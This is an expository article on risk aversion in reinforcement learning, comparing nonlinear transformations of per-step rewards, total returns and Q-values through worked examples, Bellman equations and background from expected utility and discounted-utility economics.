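# Risk aversion over sequences of rewards: transforming each step, the total or the value still to come

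## Rewards, totals and the places where a transformation can act

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from a sequence of numbers called rewards. Each reward is high when a step went well and low or negative when it went badly. Comparing ways of acting requires combining these rewards into a single score. The usual score is the sum of the rewards, averaged over the possible outcomes according to their probability. An agent that maximises this average is neutral about risk, so it treats a certain loss of 50 and a 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000 as equally bad.

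Designers who want a more careful agent usually use a curved function, under which a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. They can apply it to each reward as it arrives, to the sum of all the rewards, or to the agent's estimate of what is still to come, and the same curve can rank the agent's options differently in each case. People disagree about which choice is right, partly over the mathematics and partly over how much a bad moment should count when things end well.

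### Decisions over many steps

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, which goes back to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) define it by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, a probability distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and battery charge, the actions its possible moves, and the reward −1 for every minute on the road, with a further −50 for a collision.

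A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the simplest case it looks only at the current state. The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole sequence, with later ones discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps after the first counts as 8.1. If the process stops after a fixed number of steps, a designer can set γ to 1 and add the rewards without discounting them.

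The value V(s) of a state is the return that an agent can expect from there onwards, averaged over chance. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the same thing for a state and a first action together: take action a now, act as well as possible afterwards, and average. The Bellman equation ties the two together:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′), where V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. This makes long problems tractable. A driver who knows that a junction is on average twenty minutes from home can choose a road to it without retracing every route beyond it. Learning methods use the same shortcut. In Q-learning, for example, the agent starts with arbitrary Q-values, tries an action, observes the reward and the next state,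 and moves its old estimate some way towards the reward plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state. Under mild conditions the estimates converge to the true Q-values, and the agent can then act by choosing the action with the largest Q-value.

As Roijers and colleagues point out, the equation relies on the return being a plain sum. A sum can be split into the current reward and later rewards, but a curved function of a sum generally cannot.

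### Expected utility and the certainty equivalent

*Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) introduces risk aversion with two lotteries. One pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise, and the other pays 50 for certain. Both have a mean of 50, but most people take the certain 50.

Expected utility theory accounts for this preference by giving every outcome x a number u(x), its utility, and ranking gambles by the average of u(x) instead of the average of x. If u is concave, meaning that each further unit of x adds less utility than the one before, then the average of two points on the curve lies below the curve. The utility of the mean outcome is therefore at least as great as the mean of the utilities, and an agent with such a u will take the sure thing over a gamble with the same mean.

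Utilities have no natural unit, so they are hard to interpret. The certainty equivalent converts them back to the scale of rewards. It is the sure amount that the agent ranks equal to the gamble X, given by CE(X) = u⁻¹(E[u(X)]), where E denotes the expected value.

The function that dominates this subject is exponential utility,

u(x) = 1 − exp(−αx),

with a risk-aversion coefficient α greater than zero. Its certainty equivalent is −(1/α) ln E[exp(−αX)]. For the lottery that pays 1,000 one time in twenty, that comes to about 32 when α is 0.001 and about 5 when α is 0.01, against a mean of 50. For small α the certainty equivalent is close to the mean minus α/2 times the variance, so α acts roughly as a price per unit of spread.

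In a smaller example, α = 1 and a fair coin gives 0 on heads and −2 on tails, so the mean is −1. The utilities are u(0) = 0 and u(−2) = 1 − e² = −6.389, and their average is −3.195. The certainty equivalent x satisfies 1 − exp(−x) = −3.195, which gives x = −ln(4.195) = −1.43. The agent would accept a sure loss of up to 1.43 to avoid a gamble that loses 1 on average.

Suppose that the agent has already lost 2 before the coin toss, so that the outcomes are −2 and −4. The average utility drops to −29.99 and the certainty equivalent becomes −3.43, exactly 2 lower than before, so the coin still lowers the certainty equivalent by 1.43. The exponential is special because the agent's aversion to a given gamble does not depend on what it has already gained or lost. Economists measure the local strength of risk aversion by −u″(x)/u′(x), the rate at which the curve bends relative to its slope, and for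 the exponential this ratio equals α at every x.

### Four plans with the same expected total

So far there has been only one outcome to transform. With two steps, there is a choice of what to transform, and four small plans are enough to illustrate it. Each plan gives one reward at each step, and the agent makes no further decisions after picking a plan.

- **Steady**: −1, then −1.
- **Lumpy**: 0, then −2.
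- **Separate coins**: at each step a fresh fair coin decides between 0 and −2.
- **One coin**: a single fair coin decides both steps, so the rewards are 0 and 0 or else −2 and −2.

Every plan has an expected total of −2, so an agent that maximises the ordinary expected return is indifferent among all four. Rewards are not discounted, because discounting would make the totals depend on when the losses occur. At γ = 0.9, the lumpy plan would total −1.8 and the steady plan −1.9, because the lumpy loss comes later.

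Let f(x) = 1 − exp(−x), the exponential utility with α = 1. We need only four of its values: f(0) = 0, f(−1) = −1.718, f(−2) = −6.389 and f(−4) = −53.598.

A per-step transformation applies f to each reward and then adds the results, averaging over the coins:

- Steady: f(−1) + f(−1) = −1.718 − 1.718 = −3.44.
- Lumpy: f(0) + f(−2) = 0 − 6.389 = −6.39.
- Separate coins: each step contributes ½ f(0) + ½ f(−2) = −3.195, and two such steps make −6.39.
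- One coin: ½ [f(0) + f(0)] + ½ [f(−2) + f(−2)] = ½ (0) + ½ (−12.778) = −6.39.

When the scores of single steps are added up, a plan's average score depends only on how many times, on average, each reward occurs. The three plans tie because the lumpy plan always contains one reward of −2 and each of the two coin plans contains one on average. Whether the bad steps occur together or apart does not change the average score.

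A return transformation adds the rewards first, applies f to the total, and averages last:

- Steady: f(−2) = −6.39.
- Lumpy: f(−2) = −6.39.
- Separate coins: the total is 0 with probability ¼, −2 with probability ½ and −4 with probability ¼, which gives ¼ (0) + ½ (−6.389) + ¼ (−53.598) = −16.59.
- One coin: the total is 0 or −4, each with probability ½, which gives ½ (0) + ½ (−53.598) = −26.80.

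Here steady and lumpy tie, because both total −2 whatever happens and the calculation ignores how they get there. The two coin plans, which tied before, now score differently, because a shared coin makes the worst total twice as likely. As certainty equivalents, the four scores are −2, −2, −2.87 and −3.33. Only the order within each set of scores is meaningful. Lumpy steps and a steady total both score −6.39, but this is a coincidence of the example, and comparing the two scores is meaningless.

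| Plan | Expected total | f on each reward, then add | f on the total, then average | f on the expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | −2 | −3.44 | −6.39 | −6.39 |
| Lumpy | −2 | −6.39 | −6.39 | −6.39 |
| Separate coins | −2 | −6.39 | −16.59 | −6.39 |
| One coin | −2 | −6.39 | −26.80 | −6.39 |

The three right-hand columns match three criteria that Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, set side by side. With Rₜ for the reward at step t, they are:

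- E[Σ γᵗ f(Rₜ)], the returns of scalarised rewards;
- E[f(Σ γᵗ Rₜ)], the expected scalarised returns;
- f(E[Σ γᵗ Rₜ]), the scalarised expected returns.

In this field, "scalarise" means to turn several numbers into one. The same policy is best under all three criteria if f is a weighted sum, but a different policy can be best under each if f is curved.

Mertens and colleagues give the example of a firm that assigns three workers to three toxic tasks every day. A large dose in one day can injure a worker immediately, while moderate doses can injure through their total over a month or their long-run average over many months. In the numerical example, S-shaped curves are centred on a dose of 25 for a day and 400 for a thirty-day month. A worker who takes in 20 every day never reaches the daily midpoint but ends the month at 600, above the monthly midpoint. Another who takes in 40 on each of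 five days and nothing on the rest passes the daily midpoint five times but ends the month at only 200. Neither curve can replace the other, and they conclude that some problems need several curves at once.

Moving f from the rewards to the total also makes computation harder, because the effect of the second reward now depends on the first. In the separate-coins example, if the first reward was 0, a bad second coin takes the transformed total from 0 to −6.39, a fall of 6.39. If the first reward was −2, the same bad coin takes it from −6.39 to −53.60, a fall of 47.21. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) explains that, in general, the utility of past plus future rewards is not the sum of their separate utilities, so the ordinary Bellman equation fails and many learning methods fail with it. One remedy is to add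 a record of the reward so far to the state. The exponential causes less trouble than most functions. A past loss of 2 multiplies the differences between all remaining options by exactly e² ≈ 7.39, as it did with the two falls above, so without discounting the order of the options doesn't change.

A per-step transformation avoids the problem because the transformed rewards can be added like any other rewards, so standard methods apply unchanged.

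### Transforming the value

The last place f can act is in the choice of action. Under a value transformation, the agent learns its Q-values from untransformed rewards and applies f to those Q-values only when it compares actions.

With a single objective this changes nothing. The function f is increasing, so f(Q₁) is greater than f(Q₂) exactly when Q₁ is greater than Q₂, and the best action before the transformation is the best action after it. The last column of the table is an instance: four plans with a Q-value of −2 tie, and after the transformation they still tie, at −6.39. Nor would a steeper curve help, since the averaging over coins has already happened by the time f gets its input and the spread is gone. (An agent that explores by choosing among actions at random, with odds that depend on the gaps between Q-values, could behave differently while it is still learning. Its final choice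 of the largest value would be the same.)

Expected scalarised returns and scalarised expected returns can differ even with a single objective if a nonlinear function is applied to the total, as the −26.80 and the −6.39 for the one-coin plan show. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) treats the two as the same in conventional single-objective learning because no scalarisation function is present there. That is correct as long as the total is not transformed nonlinearly.

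When an agent has several objectives, transforming its values can change which action it prefers. Suppose that a robot keeps separate Q-values for speed and safety. Action A has values of −1 and −1, while action B has 0 for speed and −1.8 for safety. Adding these values gives −2 for A and −1.8 for B, so B wins. Transforming each value before adding gives −1.718 − 1.718 = −3.44 for A and 0 − 5.05 = −5.05 for B, so A wins. The transformation preserves the order of values within each objective but changes the trade-off between objectives, because it penalizes a shortfall concentrated in one objective more than the same total shortfall spread across both.

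The agent here avoids imbalance between expected totals, which is different from avoiding chance. If the −1 for safety under action A were the average of a fair coin flip between 0 and −2, its Q-value would still be −1 and its transformed value still −1.72. Applying f to each possible safety return before averaging would instead give −3.19.

Roijers and colleagues give an example in which this difference changes which option is better. An agent with two objectives can take a gamble that leads, with equal odds, to a state that gives rewards of (3, 0) at every step or to one that gives (0, 3), or it can go for certain to a state that gives (1, 1). The score is the product of the two objectives' totals. Averaging before multiplying gives the gamble 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and the safe state 1, leaving out a discounting factor common to both. Multiplying before averaging gives the gamble 0, because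 one of its two totals is always zero, so the safe state scores higher. They suggest averaging first suits a policy that the same user will run many times, with returns accumulating from run to run, while multiplying first suits a policy that each user will run only once or a few times. Hayes and colleagues make the same point with a commuter. If the employer is flexible about starting times, early days can make up for late ones and the average journey matters, but if every late arrival brings a fine, each journey matters separately.

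Scalarised expected returns and the value transformation are closely related but distinct methods. Scalarised expected returns scores a whole policy from its starting point, while the value transformation scores individual actions as the agent reaches each state. When f is curved, choosing the best-scoring action in each state may not produce the policy with the best overall score.

### The positions

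Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz note that, in a process that unfolds over time, one can assess risk at every stage and then aggregate the results, assess it once at the end on the accumulated reward, or use a nested calculation that runs from stage to stage. The main positions are these three options and a different view of where the curve should come from.

One view is that the transformation f should be applied to each reward, so that a bad step counts as bad regardless of the other steps. Another is that f should be applied to the total, because the total is what the agent or its user ends up with. On the recursive view, the agent works backwards and at each step replaces the uncertain value of the future with its certainty equivalent. Another view derives f from how rewards grow over time, instead of taking it as a given attitude to risk.

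## The case for transforming each reward

Suppose an insulin pump keeps a patient's blood sugar in a healthy range for nine hours and lets it fall dangerously low in the tenth. The pump's controller earns +1 for each good hour and −5 for the bad one, for a total of 4, the same as ten passable hours at 0.4 each. But very low blood sugar can cause a seizure within the hour, and the nine good hours don't prevent or undo it. Cases like this best support transforming each reward, because the harm happens at a particular step and the score should reflect it there, before the agent adds or averages the rewards.

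With f(x) = 1 − exp(−x), the ten passable hours score 10 × f(0.4) = 3.30. The nine good hours and the bad one score 9 × 0.632 − 147.41 = −141.72. If the controller averages the rewards over time before applying f, both sequences average 0.4, so they score the same for any f.

*A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, an Alignment Forum essay by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, leaves open whether to apply a nonlinear function to the reward at each timestep or to the Q-values. In a comment under the essay, Roland Pihlakas wrote that he considered both approaches valid and thought both needed more research. He said that transforming the rewards is more risk-averse and also "fair" towards individual timesteps, because it does not average out negative outcomes across time before exponentiating them, but that it makes the agent learn more slowly. These effects are his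 claims, and the comment gives no figures to support them.

The claim about risk aversion is right for the insulin pump but not in every case, because a Q-value is normally a sum of rewards, not an average. An objective that loses 1 at each of ten steps has an undiscounted Q-value of −10 at the start, and f(−10) is about −22,000, whereas transforming each reward before adding gives only −17.2. Transforming the Q-values therefore penalizes a small loss repeated over many steps more heavily, while transforming the rewards is the harsher method for a short, deep loss that gains at other steps would otherwise cancel. "Fair" describes the arithmetic here, meaning that each reward passes through f on its own, and doesn't settle whether moments in time have a moral claim to fair treatment.

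In the pump example, applying f counts the harm twice if −5 already expresses how bad the hour was compared with a good one. The per-step view is most convincing when the raw reward records a physical or financial quantity, such as a dose, a temperature or a number of minutes late, and only f expresses how harm grows with that quantity.

### How the exponential shifts weight

The slope of f at a reward x is the rate at which a small improvement there raises the score. For the exponential the slope is

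f′(x) = α exp(−αx),

so the marginal weight of a step is proportional to exp(−αx). With α = 1, a step at −3 weighs e³ ≈ 20 times as much as a step at 0. Raising the bad reward by 0.001 is worth about as much as raising the neutral one by 0.02.

To get back from transformed scores to the scale of rewards, one can use the soft minimum. For n rewards x₁, …, xₙ it is

M = −(1/α) ln [ (1/n) Σ exp(−αxᵢ) ].

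M is the constant reward that would give the same score if the agent received it at every step. The sum of the transformed rewards equals n(1 − exp(−αM)), so M and the sum always rank sequences of equal length in the same order. The insulin pump's ten hours give the following values.

| α | Soft minimum | Share of the marginal weight on the bad hour |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 (plain mean) | 0.40 | 10% |
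| 0.1 | 0.21 | 17% |
| 1 | −2.72 | 98% |
| 5 | −4.54 | over 99.9% |

As α grows further, M approaches the worst reward, −5, and the remaining gap is about (ln 10)/α.

At α = 0.1 the agent would give up roughly half its average reward to make every hour the same. At α = 1 it would rather take −2.7 every hour, for a total of −27, than have nine good hours and one at −5. Some people will find that absurd even for blood sugar, and they need a smaller α. The per-step view is only about where to apply the curve, and a designer can still make the curve far too steep.

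The formula for M is the certainty equivalent from the previous section, with steps in place of possible outcomes. The lumpy plan, which gives 0 and then −2 for certain, has a soft minimum of −1.43, the same as the certainty equivalent of a single fair coin flip between 0 and −2. An agent that transforms each reward therefore treats a guaranteed but uneven sequence exactly as it treats a gamble, and one coefficient sets its dislike of both. A designer cannot use this method to make an agent cautious about chance but relaxed about uneven rewards.

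### Four curves

The exponential is one of several functions that designers have proposed for this purpose. MORE, short for "multi-objective reward exponential", comes from a 2020 paper by M. Rolf. A 2021 workshop paper by Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, modified MORE and added alternatives. Its functions include ELA (exponential loss aversion), SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion) and LELA (linear-exponential loss aversion). The formulas for these three multiply x by a scale factor c, which serves the same purpose as α, and the table sets c to 1.

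| Function | f(x) | Slope at −3 | Slope at 0 | Slope at 3 | Upper bound | f(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORE | −exp(−x) | 20.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | −1 |
| ELA | 1 − exp(−x) | 20.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| SFELLA | ln(x + 1) if x > 0, otherwise 1 − exp(−x) | 20.1 | 1 | 0.25 | none | 0 |
| LELA | x + 1 − exp(−x) | 21.1 | 2 | 1.05 | none | 0 |

None of the four has a lower bound. ELA is the function that the examples have used so far.

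For losses the four are nearly the same, with a slope of exp(−x), or 1 + exp(−x) for LELA. They differ mainly in how they treat gains. The slope of ELA falls towards zero so quickly that large gains become almost worthless. Two rewards of 1 score 1.26 under ELA, and a single reward can never score more than 1, so the agent prefers two rewards of 1 to a reward of 0 followed by a million. Under SFELLA the slope for gains is 1/(x + 1), which falls much more slowly, and a single reward of 3 is as good as two rewards of 1. LELA is ELA plus the untransformed reward, so its slope never drops below 1, and a single reward of about 2.4 matches two rewards of 1.

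The gain needed to offset a loss elsewhere in the sequence differs even more. Under ELA, no single gain can offset a loss of 1. Under SFELLA a gain of about 4.6 can, and under LELA a gain of about 1.9. For a loss of 3, LELA requires a gain of about 21, while SFELLA requires one of about 194 million, because the logarithm has to reach 19 to cancel the exponential. Although SFELLA has no upper bound, it is effectively bounded against a loss of that size. Smith and colleagues designed the functions for inputs mostly between −3 and 3, so a loss of 3 is within the intended range.

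The penalty can also be quadratic instead of exponential. The same workshop paper describes SEBA (squared error based alignment), which leaves performance objectives untransformed. It scores safety objectives, whose values must be zero or negative, as −(cx)². With c = 1, a reward of −5 scores −25, compared with −147 under ELA.

Smith and colleagues note that the functions can be applied either to the rewards at each timestep or to the Q-values. In their own experiments they applied them to the Q-values, so the results do not test the per-step version.

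### Why the value at zero matters

MORE and ELA have the same slope everywhere and differ only by a constant of 1. If every sequence has ten steps, the constant shifts every score by 10, so the ranking stays the same. The constant matters when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts.

Suppose that a robot can wait for ten steps with a reward of 0 each, or end the episode immediately with a reward of −2. Under ELA, waiting scores 0 and ending scores −6.39, so the robot waits. Under MORE, waiting scores −10 and ending scores −7.39, so the robot ends the episode. MORE gives every reward a negative score, so each extra step lowers the total even if its reward is positive. Three steps with a reward of +1 each score −1.10 in total, which is worse than the −1 for a single step with a reward of 0.

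Smith and colleagues make f(0) = 0 a design principle, which they call zero-point consistency. An agent has to compare each action with doing nothing, which has a value of 0, so the transformation should keep good outcomes positive and bad ones negative.

A designer still has to decide which situation gets a reward of 0. If the designer adds 1 to every reward in the robot example, ten waiting steps score 6.32 under ELA, so the robot now has a reason to delay. For an agent meant to change its surroundings as little as possible, a natural zero is what would have happened without it. Smith and colleagues list the choice of zero point as an open question in their essay.

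The exponential avoids this problem when sequences have a fixed length. Adding the same amount to every reward multiplies all the differences between scores by the same factor, as a past loss did in the previous section. SFELLA does have the problem, because moving the zero changes which rewards fall on the steep side of the function.

The soft minimum can't replace the sum when sequences vary in length, because it is a kind of average. A single step with a reward of +1 and a hundred such steps both have a soft minimum of 1.

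### Discounted utility in economics

Economists have long evaluated sequences by transforming each period and then adding. In the discounted utility model, a person who consumes x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on receives

u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + …,

where u is the utility of one period's consumption and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. When u is concave, a person with a fixed amount to spend prefers a fairly even life to one of feasts and famines. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, call it the most widely used model of choice over time and credit it to the economist Paul Samuelson, who published it in 1937. He had something else in mind. As Fiévet (2022), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, points out, his paper was mainly an attempt to measure utility, and it dealt with decisions over time only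 indirectly.

A justification in terms of preferences came later. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, started from postulates about how a person ranks infinite consumption programmes. They include continuity, sensitivity, stationarity and the absence of "intertemporal complementarity", which means that consumption at one time does not alter the worth of consumption at another. Bleichrodt and colleagues restate the core of the theory as two conditions:

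- Trade-offs between today and tomorrow do not depend on what happens from the day after tomorrow onwards.
- If two programmes begin with the same consumption, removing that first period and moving everything else forward by one period does not change which of them is better.

They prove that these conditions, together with some more technical ones, hold exactly when a person ranks programmes by discounted utility with a continuous u. The discount factor is then unique, and u is fixed except for its unit and level, so adding a constant to u doesn't change the ranking. This is because every programme in the theory goes on for ever. If an agent can end an episode, adding a constant can change the ranking, as the robot example showed.

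The proof also corrects a flaw in Koopmans's axioms, which unintentionally imply that utility must be bounded when they are applied to every conceivable programme. That would rule out the exponential, which is unbounded for losses. The corrected theorem allows any continuous, non-constant u, as long as the discounted sum is well defined and finite for the programmes under consideration. An exponential can fail this condition even when the ordinary return is finite. Losses of 1, 2, 3 and so on, with a discount factor of 0.9, have an ordinary return of −100. After the transformation with α = 1, each term eventually becomes about 2.4 times as large as the last, and the sum diverges. Keeping the rewards within fixed limits prevents this.

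The condition about moving programmes forward in time determines the discount weights. Bleichrodt and colleagues call it the most critical empirical condition in the model, and observed violations have led economists to replace constant discounting with other schedules. Models with those schedules still add up the transformed periods. The per-step view depends instead on the condition about trade-offs, which some people violate for sensible reasons. Someone may find two sleepless nights in a row worse than two separate ones. If one of their next two nights will be sleepless and the third will be too, they will want the other sleepless night to come first. If they will sleep well on the third, they may not mind which it is. A defender can reply that the state should include tiredness, so that a second bad night brings a lower reward than the first. This works whenever an earlier step physically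 changes what a later one does to the person, but whoever writes the reward function has to account for those changes.

According to the economists Becker and Boyd, additive utility came to dominate economic dynamics because it simplifies the mathematics, not because economists had established that it was true. They write that its economic plausibility "was pushed aside" in the search for insights.

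### An ordinary decision process with a new reward

That simplification is just as valuable in reinforcement learning. Let r̃(s, a) be the expected value of f(R), where R is the reward for taking action a in state s. Replacing the original expected reward with r̃ gives an ordinary Markov decision process with the same states, actions and transitions, so the Bellman equation still holds. With finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so the agent doesn't need to remember its past rewards. A programmer with working Q-learning code only has to apply f to each reward as it arrives.

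In a comment on the essay by Smith and colleagues, a reader asked whether methods of this kind could just be called single-objective learning with a more complicated objective. They can when f transforms each reward, even if there are several objectives, because the designer transforms each objective's reward, adds the results and gives the agent one number per step.

Transforming each reward changes the numbers in a calculation but not its steps, as a small model of job search shows. *Dynamic Programming* (Sargent and Stachurski, 2024) describes an unemployed worker who lives for two periods. The worker can accept the current wage offer for both periods, or live on unemployment compensation in the first period and then choose between a new offer and the compensation. Suppose that the compensation is 1, the new offer is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and the discount factor is 0.9. Without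 a transformation, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and accepting a wage w is worth 1.9w, so the worker accepts any offer of at least 1.47. When every payment is transformed with f, waiting is worth 0.632 + 0.9 × 0.791 = 1.344 and accepting is worth 1.9 f(w), so the worker accepts any offer of at least 1.23.

Applying a risk measure to the total is much less convenient. *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning* (2026) calls this more principled than the approach it discusses earlier, but argues that, without a clever algorithm for the particular risk measure, the whole result has to be treated as a single reward at the last step. An agent that trades for a thousand steps would then get one piece of feedback instead of the thousand it would get from transformed rewards.

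Standard algorithms can run on transformed rewards, but they may need more data, which would fit Pihlakas's remark about slower learning. Suppose that a step gives +1 with probability 0.99 and −5 with probability 0.01. After 50 tries, the agent has a 61 per cent chance of never having seen the −5. If it has not, it estimates the plain average as 1 instead of 0.94, a small error. But it estimates the average transformed reward as 0.63 when the true figure is −0.85, so it mistakes a bad step for a good one. An agent that learns ordinary Q-values and transforms them afterwards does not have to estimate the second average. Pihlakas's comment does not explain the slower learning, but this mechanism would produce it.

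Transforming each reward is convenient, but it limits what the agent can care about. The transformed reward is still a single number that depends only on the current step, and Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that rewards of this form cannot express most risk-sensitive tasks. For example, the separate-coins and one-coin plans tie for every choice of f.

### Random rewards

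If the reward for an action is uncertain, the agent must transform each possible reward before averaging. Textbooks and planning software often describe a decision process by its expected rewards R(s, a), so it is easy to apply f to those by mistake. For the separate-coins plan, that would give −3.44, the score of the steady plan, instead of the correct −6.39.

The mistake can remove nearly all of an agent's caution. The delivery robot from the previous section loses 1 for every minute on the road and a further 50 for a collision. If one street on its route takes a minute and carries a 2 per cent chance of a collision, the expected reward for that minute is −2, so a risk-neutral robot will accept a safe detour of up to two minutes to avoid the street. With α = 0.1, a robot that transforms the expected reward will accept a detour of up to 2.1 minutes. If it instead transforms the two possible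 rewards, −1 and −51, before averaging them, the average is −3.36, compared with −0.105 for a safe minute, and the robot will accept a detour of almost 32 minutes.

A robot that learns from experience avoids the error if it applies f to each reward it receives, but one that plans from a table of average rewards can't, because the table no longer contains the −51. The table needs to list either the possible rewards with their probabilities or the average of their transformed values.

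## The case for transforming the total

For a driver trying to catch a flight, three ten-minute delays are as bad as one thirty-minute delay, because only her arrival time matters. Similarly, with money, fuel or battery charge, often only the amount left at the end matters. In such cases the agent's risk concerns the total, so the return transformation applies the utility function u to the return G and scores a policy by the expected value, E[u(G)].

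Expected utility theory supports transforming the total, but only with an extra assumption. The theory ranks gambles over outcomes, and for an agent that acts over many steps, an outcome is a whole history. A utility function on histories could depend on anything in them, including the order of good and bad steps. The extra assumption is that two histories with the same total are equally good, which is why the steady and lumpy plans tie. Someone who thinks they shouldn't tie can accept expected utility and reject only the use of the total as a summary. With the assumption, the method can distinguish the two coin plans.

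### Splitting an exponential

Howard and Matheson started this line of work in 1972 with *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. They looked for the policy with the highest certainty equivalent for an agent with constant risk sensitivity, meaning exponential utility. The exponential suits the problem because it turns sums into products. If r is the reward now and G′ is the sum of all later rewards, then

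exp(−α(r + G′)) = exp(−αr) · exp(−αG′).

Since u(x) = 1 − exp(−αx), maximising expected utility means making the average of exp(−αG) as small as possible. Let W(s) be the smallest average that the agent can achieve from state s. Then

W(s) = min over a of E[exp(−αr) W(s′)],

with W equal to 1 once the process has ended. This is the exponential Bellman equation. Substituting V(s) = −(1/α) ln W(s) puts it back on the scale of rewards:

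V(s) = max over a of −(1/α) ln E[exp(−α(r + V(s′)))].

For example, suppose the agent in the separate-coins plan can accept a certain loss of 1.2 instead of tossing the second coin, after the first has landed. With α = 1, the average of exp(−r) is ½(1 + e²) = 4.195 for tossing and e^1.2 = 3.320 for accepting the loss, so the agent accepts the loss. The first coin's result doesn't affect this choice, because it multiplies both averages by the same factor. Multiplying by the first coin's own average gives W = 4.195 × 3.320 = 13.93 for the whole plan, and a certainty equivalent of −2.63.

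Howard and Matheson used this backward calculation, called value iteration, for processes of finite duration. For processes that never end, they developed policy iteration, which starts from some policy and keeps improving it. They used it to find the fixed policy with the highest "certain equivalent gain", the certainty equivalent earned per step in the long run. According to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, Howard and Matheson assumed that under any fixed policy the process can get from any state to any other and does not cycle with a regular period.

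### Other utilities need a memory

Suppose a bank charges 5 for every unit the agent's total falls below −3. The agent's utility is then u(G) = G for G ≥ −3 and G + 5(G + 3) for G < −3, which is concave. The agent faces the same choice between paying 1.2 and tossing the second coin.

- If the first coin gave 0, paying scores −1.2 and tossing scores −1 on average, so the agent should toss.
- If the first coin gave −2, paying brings the total to −3.2, which scores −4.2. Tossing leads to −2 or −4, which score −2 and −9 and average −5.5, so the agent should pay.

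An agent whose state records only that one coin has landed cannot do both. It needs an augmented state that includes the reward so far. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe a general version that Bäuerle and Rieder published in 2014. The agent keeps track of the ordinary state s, the discounted reward y accumulated so far, and the current discount weight z, which starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of γ at each step. The Bellman equation becomes

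V(s, y, z) = max over a of E[V(s′, y + zr, γz)].

The reward enters here only by changing y, and u is applied to y when no more rewards are to come. For bounded rewards and under some continuity conditions, there is an optimal policy that depends only on these three quantities. Value iteration can approach the true values from both above and below, which gives a bound on the remaining error at each stage.

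The drawback is the size of the new state space. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 10 and there is no discounting, fifty steps can produce 501 different totals, so 100 ordinary states become 50,100. Discounting makes this much worse. With rewards of 0 or 1 and γ = 0.9, no two sequences of rewards have the same discounted sum, and after twenty steps there are more than a million possible values of y. In practice a programmer has to group nearby totals and accept some error.

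With exponential utility, the agent can drop y, since past rewards do not affect the choice. If there is also no discounting, it can drop z too, which returns the state to its original size.

### Variance, disasters and wrong models

The certainty equivalent of the return has three other readings, and each gives a separate reason to care about it.

The first is the approximation for small α, which follows from replacing exp(−αG) with 1 − αG + α²G²/2:

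CE(G) ≈ E[G] − (α/2) Var(G).

The variance of a total includes the covariances between steps. Each coin has a variance of 1, so two separate coins have a total variance of 2. With the shared coin, covariance adds another 2, which brings the total variance to 4. At α = 0.1 the approximation gives −2.10 for the separate coins and −2.20 for the shared coin, both correct to two decimal places. At α = 1 it gives −3 and −4, but the exact values are −2.87 and −3.33.

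An agent can refuse free money if its objective is the approximation, whatever the value of α. For a coin flip that pays 10 or nothing, the mean minus half the variance is 5 − 12.5 = −7.5, so an agent using the approximation with α = 1 would rather have nothing than take the flip. Under the exponential, the same flip is worth +0.69.

The second reading concerns the probability of a disaster. For any level g below the certainty equivalent,

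P(G ≤ g) ≤ exp(−α(CE − g)).

Raising the certainty equivalent lowers an upper bound on the chance of a very bad total, although the bound may be well above the true chance. This follows from Markov's inequality, which says that a positive quantity has at most a 1/k chance of being k or more times its average. Applied to exp(−αG) with α = 1, the inequality limits the chance of a total of −4 to 32 per cent for separate coins and 51 per cent for one coin. The true chances are 25 and 50 per cent.

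The third reading is about errors in the agent's model of the world. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give a formula for a wide class of risk measures which, for the exponential, becomes

CE(G) = min over Q of { E_Q[G] + (1/α) KL(Q, P) }.

P is the agent's own probability model and Q is any alternative. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far Q departs from P. One can picture an opponent who changes the probabilities to hurt the agent but incurs a penalty for every change. For a single coin with α = 1, the opponent raises the chance of −2 from 50 to 88 per cent. This lowers the mean to −1.76, and adding the penalty of 0.33 gives −1.43. In the one-coin plan, a single change to the odds lowers the expected reward at both steps, so the opponent raises the chance of the bad outcome further, to 98 per cent. The mean falls to −3.93, and adding the penalty of 0.60 gives −3.33.

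On this reading, α represents distrust of the model. A user who is neutral about risk could still want an agent with exponential utility if the model's probabilities come from patchy data. But the opponent can make an outcome more likely only if P already gives it some probability, so if the model leaves out a type of failure, no value of α will make the agent guard against it.

### Adding up independent risks

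Everything so far takes the exponential as given and works out what follows. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, start from the other end. They ask which ways of summarising a random amount by a single number have two properties:

- **Monotone**: if X has at least as good a chance as Y of exceeding every level, X gets at least as high a number.
- **Additive**: if X and Y are independent, the number for X + Y is the sum of their separate numbers.

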